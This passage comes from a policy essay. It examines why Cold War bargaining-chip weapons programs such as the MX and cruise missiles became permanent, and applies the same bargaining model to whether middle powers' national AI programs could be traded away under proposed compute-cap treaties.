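| Long-range cruise missiles | 1972 | Limits on Soviet naval cruise missiles, later on large Soviet missiles | Ground-launched version scrapped by treaty; others still in service |
| MX | 1970s; approved in 1979 | Cuts in large Soviet land-based missiles | 50 deployed from 1986; retired in 2005 |
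| Pershing II | NATO decision in 1979 | Removal of Soviet SS-20s | Scrapped under the 1987 treaty |
| Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) | 1983 | Deep cuts in Soviet long-range missiles | Trade refused; missile defense work continued under other names |
| Midgetman, a small mobile missile | 1983 | Limits on large and mobile Soviet missiles | Cancelled in 1992 before deployment |
| Binary chemical weapons | Production approved in 1985 | A ban on chemical weapons | Production ended in 1990; stocks destroyed |

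Multiple warheads, cruise missiles and SDI became permanent programs, because they continued regardless of how the talks went. The MX did too, staying in its silos for fourteen years after the treaty it was meant to help secure. The other four bargaining chips did not, so McCarthy's rule held about half the time.

That proportion deserves little weight, because eight cases are very few and they are not a random sample. They are all American weapons from one rivalry, and they are well known because people argued about them. They also overlap, since one commission recommended both the MX and the Midgetman. A different selection would change the count. For example, *Equality + Bargaining Chips = Arms Race* (Hayes, 1974) also treats the battleships that the United States agreed not to finish at the Washington Naval Conference of 1922 as a bargaining chip, and they would be a fifth exception.

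### The MX

The Air Force conceived the MX missile in the 1970s, when it feared that Soviet missiles with several warheads could destroy American missiles in their silos. Boese's *United States Retires MX Missile* recounts that early plans called for moving the new missiles around so that Moscow could not be sure where to aim. President Carter approved a mobile version in 1979, and the Air Force planned to build 200. Residents of the western states objected to the cost and the environmental damage, and feared becoming a more attractive target. By the end of 1982 the missile was almost ready for flight tests, but the government had not decided where to put it.

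In January 1983 President Reagan asked a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general, to find an answer. Its senior counselors included Henry Kissinger and Melvin Laird, who had both dealt with Safeguard as a bargaining chip. In April, the commission recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos, the kind of basing the missile had been designed to avoid (President's Commission on Strategic Forces, 1983).

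The commission's first reason was about bargaining. It said the 1972 treaty on missile defenses had come about only because the United States was building a defense of its own. The commission called it "illusory" to expect a good agreement on land-based missiles if the country cancelled the only new one it could deploy that decade. But it also gave reasons unrelated to bargaining. Cancelling the MX after spending more than $5 billion would suggest a lack of national will. The United States needed to be able to destroy hardened Soviet targets. Its existing missiles were aging, and they would have kept aging even if a treaty had dealt with the Soviet threat. A large missile could also carry decoys if Moscow expanded its defenses, and could launch satellites in an emergency.

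Two months later Kenneth Adelman, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Senate that the United States would go ahead with the MX unless the Soviet Union gave up its medium and heavy land-based missiles, according to press clippings in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *MX Missiles* (1983). The Soviet Union had 818 of these missiles, and American negotiators were already asking it to cut them to 210. To stop the MX, it would have to make even deeper cuts in exchange for 100 American missiles that had not yet been built.

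Senator Sam Nunn said the letter showed that the MX was "indeed a bargaining chip" and that only the price was in question. Administration officials, who seemed less sure, called the letter's wording unfortunate, and one said Soviet acceptance was "just not in the cards". Senator William Cohen, who wanted both countries to retire two old warheads for each new one, announced that he would stop voting for the MX because he did not want his proposal to become just a step toward buying the missile. The Federation of American Scientists had already mocked the MX as a "non-negotiable bargaining chip".

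The MX helped produce a bargain in Washington. Moderate Democrats, including Representative Les Aspin, voted that May to release money for flight tests after Reagan promised in writing to pursue arms control seriously. Eighteen Republican senators told him that their votes did not endorse 100 missiles, and that they expected a more flexible negotiating position and a smaller, single-warhead missile. Legislators had thus used the MX to gain concessions from their own president, who then had less reason to trade it away in talks with Moscow.

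Congress eventually capped deployment of the MX missile at 50. The first missiles entered service in Wyoming in 1986 and the last in 1988. CSIS's *LGM-118 Peacekeeper (MX)* counts 114 built by the end of 1988. The Air Force hoped to put more on trains.

### Did START restrain it?

Woolf says that the MX never really served as a bargaining chip. Her reasons are that START, the 1991 treaty on long-range forces, did not restrain the missile, and that there is no evidence Reagan's administration planned to cancel it. Adelman's letter qualifies the second point, because it at least described a trade. Jack Matlock, Reagan's ambassador in Moscow, also told Boese in 2005 that the MX had been a "negotiating chip" for Reagan. Reagan may well have been willing to give up the missile for extraordinary concessions, but his officials did not expect Moscow to make them, so Woolf is right about the missile's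 role in the talks.

Cooper credits START with curtailing MX production and ending both the rail-based version and the Midgetman. This claim relies on the order of events, but Congress capped the silo-based missiles years before the treaty. Cooper also describes the MX as a heavy missile, a type START strictly limited. But the President's Commission on Strategic Forces noted that the MX counted as light under the earlier SALT II treaty, and START's limit on heavy missiles applied in practice to the Soviet SS-18. The treaty's only direct effect on the MX seems to have been to limit it to ten warheads, though it could have carried twelve.

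Cooper has a better case on the rail-based missiles. President George H. W. Bush cancelled them in September 1991, two months after signing START. But a failed coup in Moscow had weakened the Soviet government between the two events, and Boese attributes the decision to the end of the Cold War. START may have made the cancellation easier to defend, but it did not require it, since the treaty allowed each country 1,100 warheads on mobile missiles, enough for 50 rail-based MXs and many Midgetmen.

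The trade that the Scowcroft Commission had in mind finally appeared in START II, which Bush and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, signed in January 1993, after a Soviet collapse that nobody could have planned on in 1983. The treaty banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead, so the United States would give up the MX and Russia would give up the SS-18. Woolf accepts that Washington used the MX as a bargaining chip here, but adds that the Pentagon had by then lost interest in the missile.

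START II never took effect. Russia withdrew in 2002 after the United States left the treaty on missile defenses, and it kept its SS-18s while developing a ten-warhead replacement. The United States still retired its last MX on 19 September 2005, without getting the SS-18s in return. F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *Martin Marietta LGM-118A Peacekeeper* attributes this to START II and the changed strategic situation. In Space War's *US Completes Deactivation Of Peacekeeper ICBMs*, a State Department official cites the Moscow Treaty of 2002 instead. Neither treaty required the retirement, since START II had never taken effect and the Moscow Treaty limited total deployed warheads without singling out the MX. According to Boese, American leaders no longer saw a need for the missile.

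### How programs take root

In the bargaining model described earlier, the owner will trade a program only if its finished value, *v*, minus the remaining cost of finishing it, *d*, is less than the value of the concession, *g*. A program becomes harder to trade when *v* rises or when *d* or *g* falls. A trade also requires that the program would harm the rival more (*h*) than making the concession would (*k*). The concession sought for the MX in 1983 probably failed this condition, since Moscow would have had to give up the core of its land-based force to avoid 100 missiles.

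Persuading legislators to fund a weapon tends to raise *v*. Hayes points out that an intelligent rival will not make concessions to remove a weapon its owner doesn't seem to want, so the government has to argue publicly that the weapon is necessary. Officials, scholars and voters may come to believe the argument. Even officials who don't believe it will find it awkward to tell Congress later that the country can manage without the weapon. The Scowcroft Commission's long list of reasons for building the MX made the missile easier to fund but harder to give away.

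A weapons program also has value to contractors and their workers, who benefit from production whether or not the weapon is useful. A July 1983 Wall Street Journal article in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library file reports that units of Avco, a company that stood to profit from the MX, paid $4,000 in fees in one day to Representative William Chappell, who sat on the subcommittee that oversaw the Pentagon's budget. He already supported the missile, so the money may have rewarded his opinion rather than changed it. A Soviet concession would not have replaced the business contractors would lose if the MX were traded away, so no negotiator could have offset that part of *v*.

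The armed services can also adopt a weapon as their own, as the Pentagon did with MIRVs. State Department officials wanted to ban them, but the White House and the Pentagon opposed this, according to *Diverting the Arms Race*. A ban would have been easiest around 1970, before the Soviet Union had tested any MIRVs. *Salt I* (1978), a study of the first strategic arms talks, regards the failure to ban them as the talks' main shortcoming and finds that Washington gave Moscow no reason to think it was serious about a ban. *Special SALT Brief Notes* (1972), a set of American talking points, says one advantage of the agreement was that it interrupted Soviet programs without affecting American MIRVs.

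Keeping the MIRVs also gave the Soviet Union time to catch up. It tested its first in August 1973, and Kissinger spent much of the next year trying to negotiate limits. In July 1974 President Nixon proposed limits of 1,050 missiles with multiple warheads for the United States and 550 to 700 for the Soviet Union. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wanted about 1,000, and that November the two governments agreed on a ceiling of 1,320 each. American MIRVs did less relative harm once the Soviet Union had its own, so *h* had fallen.

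Hayes adds that satellites could detect tests but could not count the warheads inside a missile. Once the Americans had finished testing, Moscow could no longer be confident that they would observe a ban, but the model requires the rival to trust the owner's promise. The Soviet missiles were also larger, so they could carry bigger warheads. *SALT II*, a history from the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, describes the fear that a couple of hundred of these missiles could destroy America's best land-based missiles in a surprise attack. That fear had produced the MX, so the United States had helped to create demand for one weapon by refusing to trade away another.

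The cruise missile is an example of a weapon that acquired new missions. *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (Huisken, 1980) traces the American program to June 1972, within a month of the signing of the first strategic arms agreements. Defense Secretary Laird wanted to show that the United States would match the Soviet buildup. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, wanted a small, low-flying weapon in case Soviet air defenses became able to stop ballistic warheads. Huisken finds neither man's rationale convincing, but sees clear evidence of a bargaining motive. Moscow had refused to discuss its own naval cruise missiles, and American officials thought it would keep refusing until the United States had a comparable weapon. William Clements, who became deputy defense secretary in 1973, recalled in an interview quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Cruise Missiles* (2010) that Kissinger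 had approved his proposal to go ahead with the program.

The Pentagon later found uses for the missile. In 1976 it reassigned the submarine-launched version to Europe, and in 1977 it began a ground-launched version for use there too. After Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber, his administration presented air-launched cruise missiles as a counterweight to the Soviet lead in large land-based missiles. Each new role raised *v*, and Huisken observes that American negotiators had less and less freedom to accept limits because of the growing enthusiasm for the missile.

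Moscow may have missed its best chance to bargain over the cruise missile by waiting. Huisken suggests, tentatively, that Soviet officials dismissed the missile as a bargaining chip until about the middle of 1974 and became worried only as the program became established. By the time Moscow was willing to make concessions, Washington had grown more reluctant to give it up. The model treats *v* and *h* as separate quantities, but in this case they rose together, because the qualities that alarmed the Soviet military also appealed to the American military.

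Slow talks have a different effect, letting *d* fall to zero. START took nine years to negotiate, while the first MX entered service only three years after the Scowcroft report. When the negotiators finished, the silo-based missiles were already built, but the rail-based version and the Midgetman still needed a lot of money. Bush cancelled both within six months of signing the treaty and kept the 50 missiles in their silos. All three programs faced the same treaty and the same collapsing rival, so the cost of finishing each one is a good explanation for why he kept only the first, though mobile missiles had other drawbacks.

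Getting a treaty approved can also require commitments to weapons programs that offset part of what the treaty gains. The OSD Historical Office records that the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the strategic arms talks on condition that research on new offensive weapons continued. Trachtenberg (2021), in *Overselling and Underperforming*, writes that the Nixon and Carter administrations presented their agreements as good for American security only if important modernization programs went ahead. When the Senate approved New START in 2010, it declared in its resolution that the United States was committed to replacing its strategic delivery systems.

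Such promises reduce *g*. Suppose, in the model's invented units, that finishing a weapon would cost 2 and the rival's concession is worth 8. The owner will trade away any weapon worth up to 10. If it must also spend 3 on promises to get the treaty approved, the concession's net value falls to 5, and the owner will keep any weapon worth more than 7. The promises aren't always kept, however. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official critical of arms control, complains that the United States often failed to carry out the modernization it had called essential.

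### Why the others ended

In the programs that ended, the owner was usually only weakly attached to the weapon. Safeguard performed poorly for its cost, and a finished weapon that is expensive to run has a lower *v*. The United States was also ambivalent about the Pershing II from the start, and in 1981 it announced what it would accept in return for giving up the missile.

The Midgetman never had strong support in the Pentagon. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces wanted a missile of about fifteen tons with a single warhead, so that an attacker could never destroy several warheads with one. It hoped the missile would enter service by the early 1990s and saw the MX partly as a way to help the transition. But The New Leader's *The Politics of Saving the MX* reported in 1983 that the military had little enthusiasm for the small missile. Congress had asked for it partly in exchange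 for supporting the MX. The MX, the stopgap, served for nineteen years, but the Midgetman never entered service. It is also unclear whether the United States got anything in return for giving up the Midgetman. Cooper argues that START removed the Soviet advantage the missile was meant to offset, which is possible, but the treaty would have allowed the United States to build the missile.

Binary chemical weapons are a better example of a bargaining chip that ended in an agreement. The Reagan administration wanted them both to replace old stocks and to give Moscow a reason to accept a ban. Many legislators disliked the idea, and in 1983 Bush, then vice president, twice broke a tie in the Senate to save the production plans. Congress approved production in 1985, and it began in December 1987. By then Mikhail Gorbachev had announced that the Soviet Union had stopped making chemical weapons. In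 June 1990 he and Bush agreed that both countries would end production and destroy most of their stocks. A worldwide convention followed in 1993, and the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons in 2023.

A supporter of the program could argue that the 1985 vote put pressure on Moscow, and a sceptic could argue that Gorbachev was looking for weapons to cut anyway. The order of events is not enough to tell which is right. But the binary program was easy to give up, because the United States had many other ways to deter an attack and much of Congress had never wanted it.

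New leaders helped because they had less to lose by making a concession. Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West and a lighter military burden, so *k* was lower for him than for his predecessors. It was lower still for Yeltsin, because Russia could not afford to maintain all its missiles. But a low *k* can be temporary. Woolf argues that Russia accepted START II from a position of weakness and withdrew to improve that position, so a rival may sign a treaty while *k* is low and then not carry out the concession.

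### The case for meaning to keep it

People who favor negotiating from strength can reply that these causes of permanence also make a bargaining chip effective. A rival won't fear a weapon that nobody means to keep. If a government advertised its willingness to cancel a weapon, avoided finding any use for it and kept contractors away, it could trade the weapon away easily, but a rival would concede little in return.

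SDI, Reagan's missile defense program, is their best example. Reagan refused to trade it away at Reykjavik, and Gorbachev later stopped insisting on limits to it as a condition of both the INF Treaty and START. Cooper thinks Soviet fear of a breakthrough in missile defense helped bring Moscow to negotiate, although he acknowledges that other researchers, such as the Russian arms-control expert Pavel Podvig, give more weight to Gorbachev himself. If Cooper is right, the program had influence because Reagan would not trade it away.

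That would be an argument for building weapons one wants to keep rather than weapons to trade. SDI's history fits what McCarthy would have predicted. It never produced the shield against a massive attack that Reagan had hoped for, but Defense Secretary Aspin renamed the organization in 1993 and kept the research going. The United States later left the treaty on missile defenses and soon began installing interceptors against small attacks.

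Permanence can also be a good result. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington security think tank, writes in Arms Control Wonk that cruise missiles began as a negotiating maneuver but proved valuable with conventional warheads. He thinks they also helped shift the Pentagon's interest away from nuclear weapons. A treaty banning them in the 1970s would have prevented these benefits, though nobody defending the program in 1972 was promising them.

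Trachtenberg makes a broader case against giving weapons up. The United States limited and then closed its missile defenses, he writes, yet the number of Soviet strategic nuclear weapons reportedly grew from about 2,500 in 1972 to more than 10,000 by the late 1980s. But much of that growth came from putting multiple warheads (MIRVs) on each missile, which the 1972 agreements had left unrestricted partly because Washington wanted to do the same. His figures therefore support the case for having traded away MIRVs at least as well as they support his own.

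A government that would want the weapon anyway loses little if the trade fails. The case is harder when legislators approve a weapon mainly because they expect a trade, but the officials in charge of it don't expect one. The New Leader called the Scowcroft Commission's findings "a recipe for acquiring the MX, nothing more". That was too harsh, because the commission also proposed smaller missiles and arms control. But of the two new land-based missiles it proposed, the United States deployed only the MX.

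### Signs to watch for

An observer can look for evidence of permanence while a program is still under way:

1. Officials will not commit themselves to a price. Reagan announced his terms for the Pershing II in a speech and kept to them, whereas other officials began to qualify Adelman's terms for the MX on the day they became public.
2. Most of the official reasons for the program would still apply after a deal. No Soviet concession could have met the need for a missile that launched satellites.
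3. The program keeps acquiring new versions or missions, as the cruise missile did between 1976 and 1979.
4. Builders will probably finish before negotiators do. A scheduled pause, or a deployment date that leaves time for talks, makes a trade more plausible.
5. The government is promising new weapons to win votes for the agreement that is supposed to limit them.

These signs come from the same eight cases they seem to explain, so they need testing on others. Even among the eight, they would have misled an observer in the summer of 1983. The observer could have guessed correctly that the MX would outlast the talks and that the Pershing II might not. But the Midgetman would wrongly have seemed the most permanent of the three, because it had a military purpose of its own and supporters in both parties, and no one had announced what it would be traded for.

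## Could a national AI program be traded away, and what if many states build one?

A national AI program would be more like the weapons governments have kept than the ones they have traded away. Companies would profit from it, public services would come to rely on it, and most of the reasons for having it would remain after any treaty. But it would need heavy new spending every year, which would give the government a recurring reason to end it.

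In the bargaining model used for the weapons, a trade happens only if the program would harm the rival (*h*) more than the concession would (*k*). The program's value to its owner (*v*) must also exceed the remaining cost of building it (*d*), but the difference must be smaller than the concession's value to the owner (*g*).

### Value, harm and running costs

An AI program has a high *v* because people use it every day, and this makes a trade less likely. Unlike a missile in a silo, a model can bring in revenue, and hospitals, firms and armies can all use it at once. The program is also insurance against dependence on American or Chinese AI, which Brookings warns would expose a middle power's economic, social and political systems to decisions made elsewhere. A foreign government can't easily compensate a state for giving up that protection, since it could later withdraw any access it offers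 in return.

A program far behind the frontier has a low *h*, which also makes a trade less likely. Washington would lose little if one more country trained a model weaker than several that country could already download, so it would offer little to prevent this. The harm is larger if the model can do something dangerous, if its owner publishes it for anyone to use, or if the superpowers have paused and the follower could catch up. As with the cruise missile, though, *v* and *h* tend to rise together, because a program good enough to worry a superpower is also one its owner would be very reluctant to give up.

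Unlike the remaining cost of a weapon, the remaining cost of an AI program, *d*, never falls to zero, because each generation of models needs new money. Global AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, a country that held 3 percent of the total and bought no more chips would have about 0.9 percent a year later.

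This can make a trade easier or harder. Take the earlier invented numbers, with a concession worth 8 and a next generation that costs 5. The owner would trade away a program worth 10, because continuing would gain it only 5, though it would have kept a finished missile of the same value. But nobody would expect the owner to spend 5 to continue a program worth 4, so a rival can wait for the budget to run out instead of making the concession.

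A state that stops training also keeps its existing model, which might serve its hospitals for some time. It gives up future models, so at first it loses less than the word "closure" suggests. The later loss depends on whether the other government keeps the agreement. Washington withdrew access to American models in June 2026 with only a letter. Suppose a country closes its program in return for guaranteed access to those models, and Washington cuts off that access two years later. If global capacity had kept growing at the same rate, the country would need nearly eleven times its old computing power to regain its old share.

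### What a state could offer short of closure

A government could offer to limit its program instead of ending it. The four most plausible offers differ in how easily the state could go back on them and how well others could check them:

| Offer | Could the state reverse it? | Could others check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on training compute | Yes, quickly, if it keeps its chips | Fairly well in large data centers, poorly in small ones |
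| No release of model weights | It could publish at any time, but could not recall what it had published | Public release is obvious; private copying is not |
| Inspection | Yes, by expelling the inspectors, who would keep what they had learned | Inspectors see only the sites they can find and enter |
| Merger into a joint project | With difficulty, once staff and chips have moved | Partners see the joint work, but not what a member kept at home |

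The most detailed proposal for capping training comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains the full text of a draft treaty. It would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. A less restrictive proposal, *New AI safety treaty paper out*, would set a threshold above which developers need rigorous oversight.

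The MIRI limit is low enough to stop most national programs. It is a hundredth of the Californian threshold that Mistral and Cohere fall below. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take two years to reach the MIRI limit. At the same efficiency, the thousand or so chips that South Korea gave each of its teams would reach it in about twelve days, if each chip were only as fast as an H100. To join this treaty, a middle power would have to give up its frontier ambitions, whether or not it was compensated.

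At present, outsiders could only partly check whether a state was keeping to a cap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent methods. Three rely on hardware: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, national intelligence, and interviews with staff. Governments could start using the methods that rely on people with little preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A determined state could probably evade the hardware checks until engineers have done much more work on them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes many methods as feasible but often still only ideas.

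Smaller programs are harder to check. Scher and colleagues think a data center with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for months. A modest national program might therefore be near or below the minimum size at which another government could be confident that the program had stopped.

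A promise not to release weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would be a small concession for a state that sells access to its model and a large one for a state that competes by giving its model away. If the model is second-rate, this is also the offer most likely to interest a superpower, because publishing the weights puts the model in the hands of people no government controls. But the promise works only before publication. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights already in circulation, and propose instead to limit further training of old models to 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

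A state could merge its AI program into a joint one instead of closing it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies start with a pilot project, invest more if it works, and then merge their remaining frontier projects into it. Members would gain access to advanced chips. A middle power would keep a share in a frontier program, so it would lose much less than if it closed its own. But it would still lose its independence, which had been one of the main reasons to build, because Washington would lead the project.

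### Copies, people and owners

When the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed missiles under the INF Treaty, each could count the other's destroyed missiles. A government that closes an AI program can't offer equivalent proof, because someone could copy the model weights before inspectors arrive without changing the original files. A hidden copy would run on a modest number of chips. It would gradually fall behind newer models, but it could be dangerous in the meantime if the closed program had been a serious concern.

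The program's staff would also still know how to build another. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Under their proposed treaty, American and Chinese officials would interview former researchers and monitor where they work. They cite the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. A follow-up post by MIRI suggests paying for AI researchers to move into safer work, which would also make them more expensive for other states to hire.

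Those researchers would need less computing power each year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three annually, so after four years a team could rebuild the closed program's model with about an eightieth of the original computation. Their treaty restricts research as well as chips for this reason. Without such a restriction, closing the program would only delay the state's return to that capability, and a superpower would pay less for the closure.

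Private ownership limits what a government can promise. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to *Hyperscalers control most compute* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Governments can still restrain companies on their territory, as the June order showed. The United States has also passed laws to make private firms comply with treaties, including one in 1998 for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues would let companies keep their chips, subject to monitoring. If the American government had to seize the chips, the Constitution would require it to pay compensation.

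Compensation reduces the net value of the concession, *g*. A government also can't order a company's researchers to stay in the country, and it has no authority over data centers that the company rents abroad. Planning to trade the program away may even make it harder to fund. South Korea expects companies to match its public spending, and those companies would presumably hesitate if ministers said they hoped to give up the result in a negotiation. A government could reassure them by promising not to trade the program, but then it could no longer offer the program as a concession.

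### Whom the draft treaties would admit

So far the trade has involved one program and one buyer. If several middle powers build programs for the same reason, the result depends on what makes a state necessary to an agreement.

Any country could join MIRI's draft treaty, but the United States and China would hold most of the power. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and each could veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. Scher and colleagues expect that states with "significant power or specific leverage" over AI development might join the council later, but they want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. Because the council decides by consensus, both founders would presumably have to accept any new member.

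A council seat would be worth having. In any member country, a training run between the two thresholds would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. A Canadian developer would therefore need China's approval for a run of that size, but Canada would have no right to approve or reject a Chinese one. The council could invite other members to join its debates and show them sensitive information without giving them a seat.

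These rules reward a state for becoming hard to leave out. A state can do that by building a frontier program, but "specific leverage" could equally describe the Netherlands or Taiwan, which MIRI names as key players because of their place in the chip supply chain. The draft has no cut-off date like the 1967 one that fixed who counted as a nuclear-weapon state. A date in the past would remove the incentive to build, since no newcomer could qualify. But if governments expected a cut-off without knowing when it would come, that would be worse than having none, because each would hurry to qualify before it.

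Other proposals use different tests. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its AI regulation. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a treaty that takes effect once its members account for 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. India or Brazil would count towards those totals without training any models. Members would pressure the superpowers with trade restrictions and sanctions.

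That treaty would give nobody a reason to build, but it would depend on hurting a superpower enough to change its mind. Even by the proposal's own account, complete economic isolation might fail once a superpower believed superintelligence was within reach. The MIRI draft's problem is instead that it gives outsiders a reason to build, because it recognizes who could break the agreement.

### Who gets a veto?

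A small state's bargaining power depends on how much of the world's AI computing power an agreement must cover. Suppose five states have 70, 20, 4, 3 and 3 percent of it. If the agreement must cover 90 percent, the two largest states can reach it without the others. At 95 percent, they need any two of the three small states. At 98 percent, they need all three, so each small state has a veto.

One way to measure this influence is to imagine the five states signing in random order and count how often each provides the signature that completes the agreement. This measure, the Shapley-Shubik index, gives the following results:

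| Coverage required | Small states needed | Influence of each large state | Influence of each small state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | None | 50 percent | 0 |
| 95 percent | Any two | 35 percent | 10 percent |
| 98 percent | All three | 20 percent | 20 percent |

If an agreement must cover 98 percent of the computing power, a state with 3 percent counts as much as one with 70 percent, because the agreement fails without either. If it only has to cover 95 percent, the small states compete, because the first two to accept a modest offer complete the agreement and the third may get nothing.

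In general, a state has a veto if its share is larger than the share the agreement can leave out. Further building can create a veto or remove one. If five small states had 2 percent each, a 98 percent agreement would need any four of them, so none could block it alone. Each builder would have less influence than it had hoped for, but the negotiation would still be harder because the agreement would now need six signatures instead of five.

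The actual shares depend on what one counts. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* put the United States at about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters in May 2025 and China at 15 percent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that by 2031 China will have about 15 percent of AI computing power, Europe 5 percent, and the rest of the world outside the United States 11 percent. That would leave the United States with 69 percent, so it and China together would have about 84 percent and could no longer reach 90 percent by themselves.

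Those figures are chip counts, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI computing power is probably used outside those labs. In an August 2026 chart that Poleg built on Epoch's database, the United States and China account for nearly all the computing used to train frontier models, so a middle power's share is tiny. If an agreement counts chips instead, a state can raise its share by hosting data centers, even American-owned ones, without training anything. MIRI says it is vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join, and would offer them inducements, without considering whether they have built a model.

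The superpowers would also influence the coverage requirement, and they have alternatives to making concessions for the last few percent. The MIRI draft would deny chips to countries outside the agreement, whose existing stock would wear out and become obsolete. It would also allow members to sabotage or, as a last resort, bomb a project heading for superintelligence. In the bargaining model, a rival won't make a concession if it has a better alternative. A small state's veto is therefore worth most when its program is too large to ignore and its government would be hard to coerce.

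### How peace talks can encourage arming

The prospect of talks can also encourage states to build for reasons unrelated to who gets a seat. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) analyzes a model in which two states dispute something valuable. Each secretly decides whether to arm, then demands a share. If the demands add up to more than the whole, the states fight a war that destroys part of it.

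To use invented numbers, suppose that the prize is worth 1, that war destroys a fifth of it, and that an armed state beats an unarmed one seven times in eight. Arming costs 0.14. Two unarmed states split the prize equally. An armed state gets 0.7 against an unarmed one, which is what it could expect from fighting. Two armed states go to war, and each can expect 0.4. In equilibrium, each state arms with a probability of 60 percent. Arming would be the better choice if its opponent were less likely than that to arm, and the worse choice if its opponent were more likely to. War breaks out when both have armed, which happens 36 percent of the time.

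If the two states can talk before making their demands, some pairs discover that both are armed and settle instead of fighting. If talks settle one such meeting in sixteen, arming becomes less dangerous, so states do it more often. Because the risk of war was the only thing discouraging a state from arming, equilibrium returns only when an armed state again has a 60 percent chance of ending up in a war. That requires each state's probability of arming to rise to 64 percent. The overall chance of war is then 64 percent of 60 percent, or 38.4 percent, which is higher than without talks.

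A mediator can avoid this effect. Each state privately tells the mediator whether it has armed, and the mediator proposes a settlement. When only one has armed, the mediator sometimes proposes an equal split without revealing that the other is unarmed. The armed state accepts because it might be facing an armed opponent. Unarmed states therefore do better than in open talks, so fewer states arm. The mediator must be willing to withdraw when both states say they are armed, since otherwise unarmed states would claim to be armed.

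| | Chance that each state arms | Chance of war | Combined value to the two states |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 60 percent | 36 percent | 0.76 |
| Direct talks | 64 percent | 38 percent | 0.74 |
| Mediated talks | 53 percent | 25 percent | 0.80 |

The example agrees with Meirowitz and colleagues' two main results. Direct talks that make peace more likely at any given level of arming lead to more arming and more war overall, while the best form of mediation reduces both. But the proofs cover only intermediate arming costs, which with these numbers means a narrow range between about 0.133 and 0.15.

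The model also fits AI imperfectly. It has only two states, and its results depend on states arming in secret. Governments that build AI to gain influence will want others to know about it, though they may hide how capable their models are. Meirowitz and colleagues leave open whether better inspection would lead to more arming or less. The incentive is the part of the model most likely to carry over to AI. If governments expect talks to protect them from the worst consequences of a race, they have less reason to stay out of one.

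The result on mediation is more encouraging for states without a program. The mediator in the model relies only on a reputation for confidentiality and a willingness to leave, and has no army, money to offer or secret information. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that some middle powers could broker between the United States and China if they have both technological capacity and room for maneuver. A broker would need enough expertise to understand what each side was reporting, but nothing in the 2019 model suggests that it would need a frontier AI model. But it would need an invitation, and the dialogue that Washington and Beijing opened in 2026 has no role for a third party.

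### Could more builders help?

Supporters of national programs can reply that if more states built AI, more governments would have a reason to bargain. A state with a program can do more than ask others to stop, because it can offer to stop too. It would also have engineers who understood what a proposed limit meant, and something to lose if the race continued.

The superpowers might become keener on a wide agreement as well. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but didn't enforce the limits elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. A third program close to the frontier would shorten that period. In the 1960s, fear that many countries would get nuclear weapons gave the United States and the Soviet Union a similar reason to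 seek an agreement.

That precedent supports only half of the reply. The superpowers did cooperate, but they used the Non-Proliferation Treaty to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. More national AI programs would also mean more companies with an interest in continuing. MIRI expects firms outside an agreement to lobby their governments against joining, since they could make huge profits by developing AI further than their competitors were allowed to. Many national programs would probably make the superpowers want a wider agreement, but they are less likely to give most of the countries building AI a say in the terms.

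### Leaving an agreement

Whether a state would trade its program away also depends on whether it could later reverse that decision. Finke (2026) surveyed major arms-control and environmental treaties in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* and found that none set out the conditions under which its limits would no longer be needed. The treaties mainly cover how a member may leave. Several require it to declare that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk and to give a few months' notice.

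Countries have used withdrawal clauses to leave treaties that became inconvenient, as the United States did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which ended two years later. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, although many members still don't recognize the withdrawal.

For AI, Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

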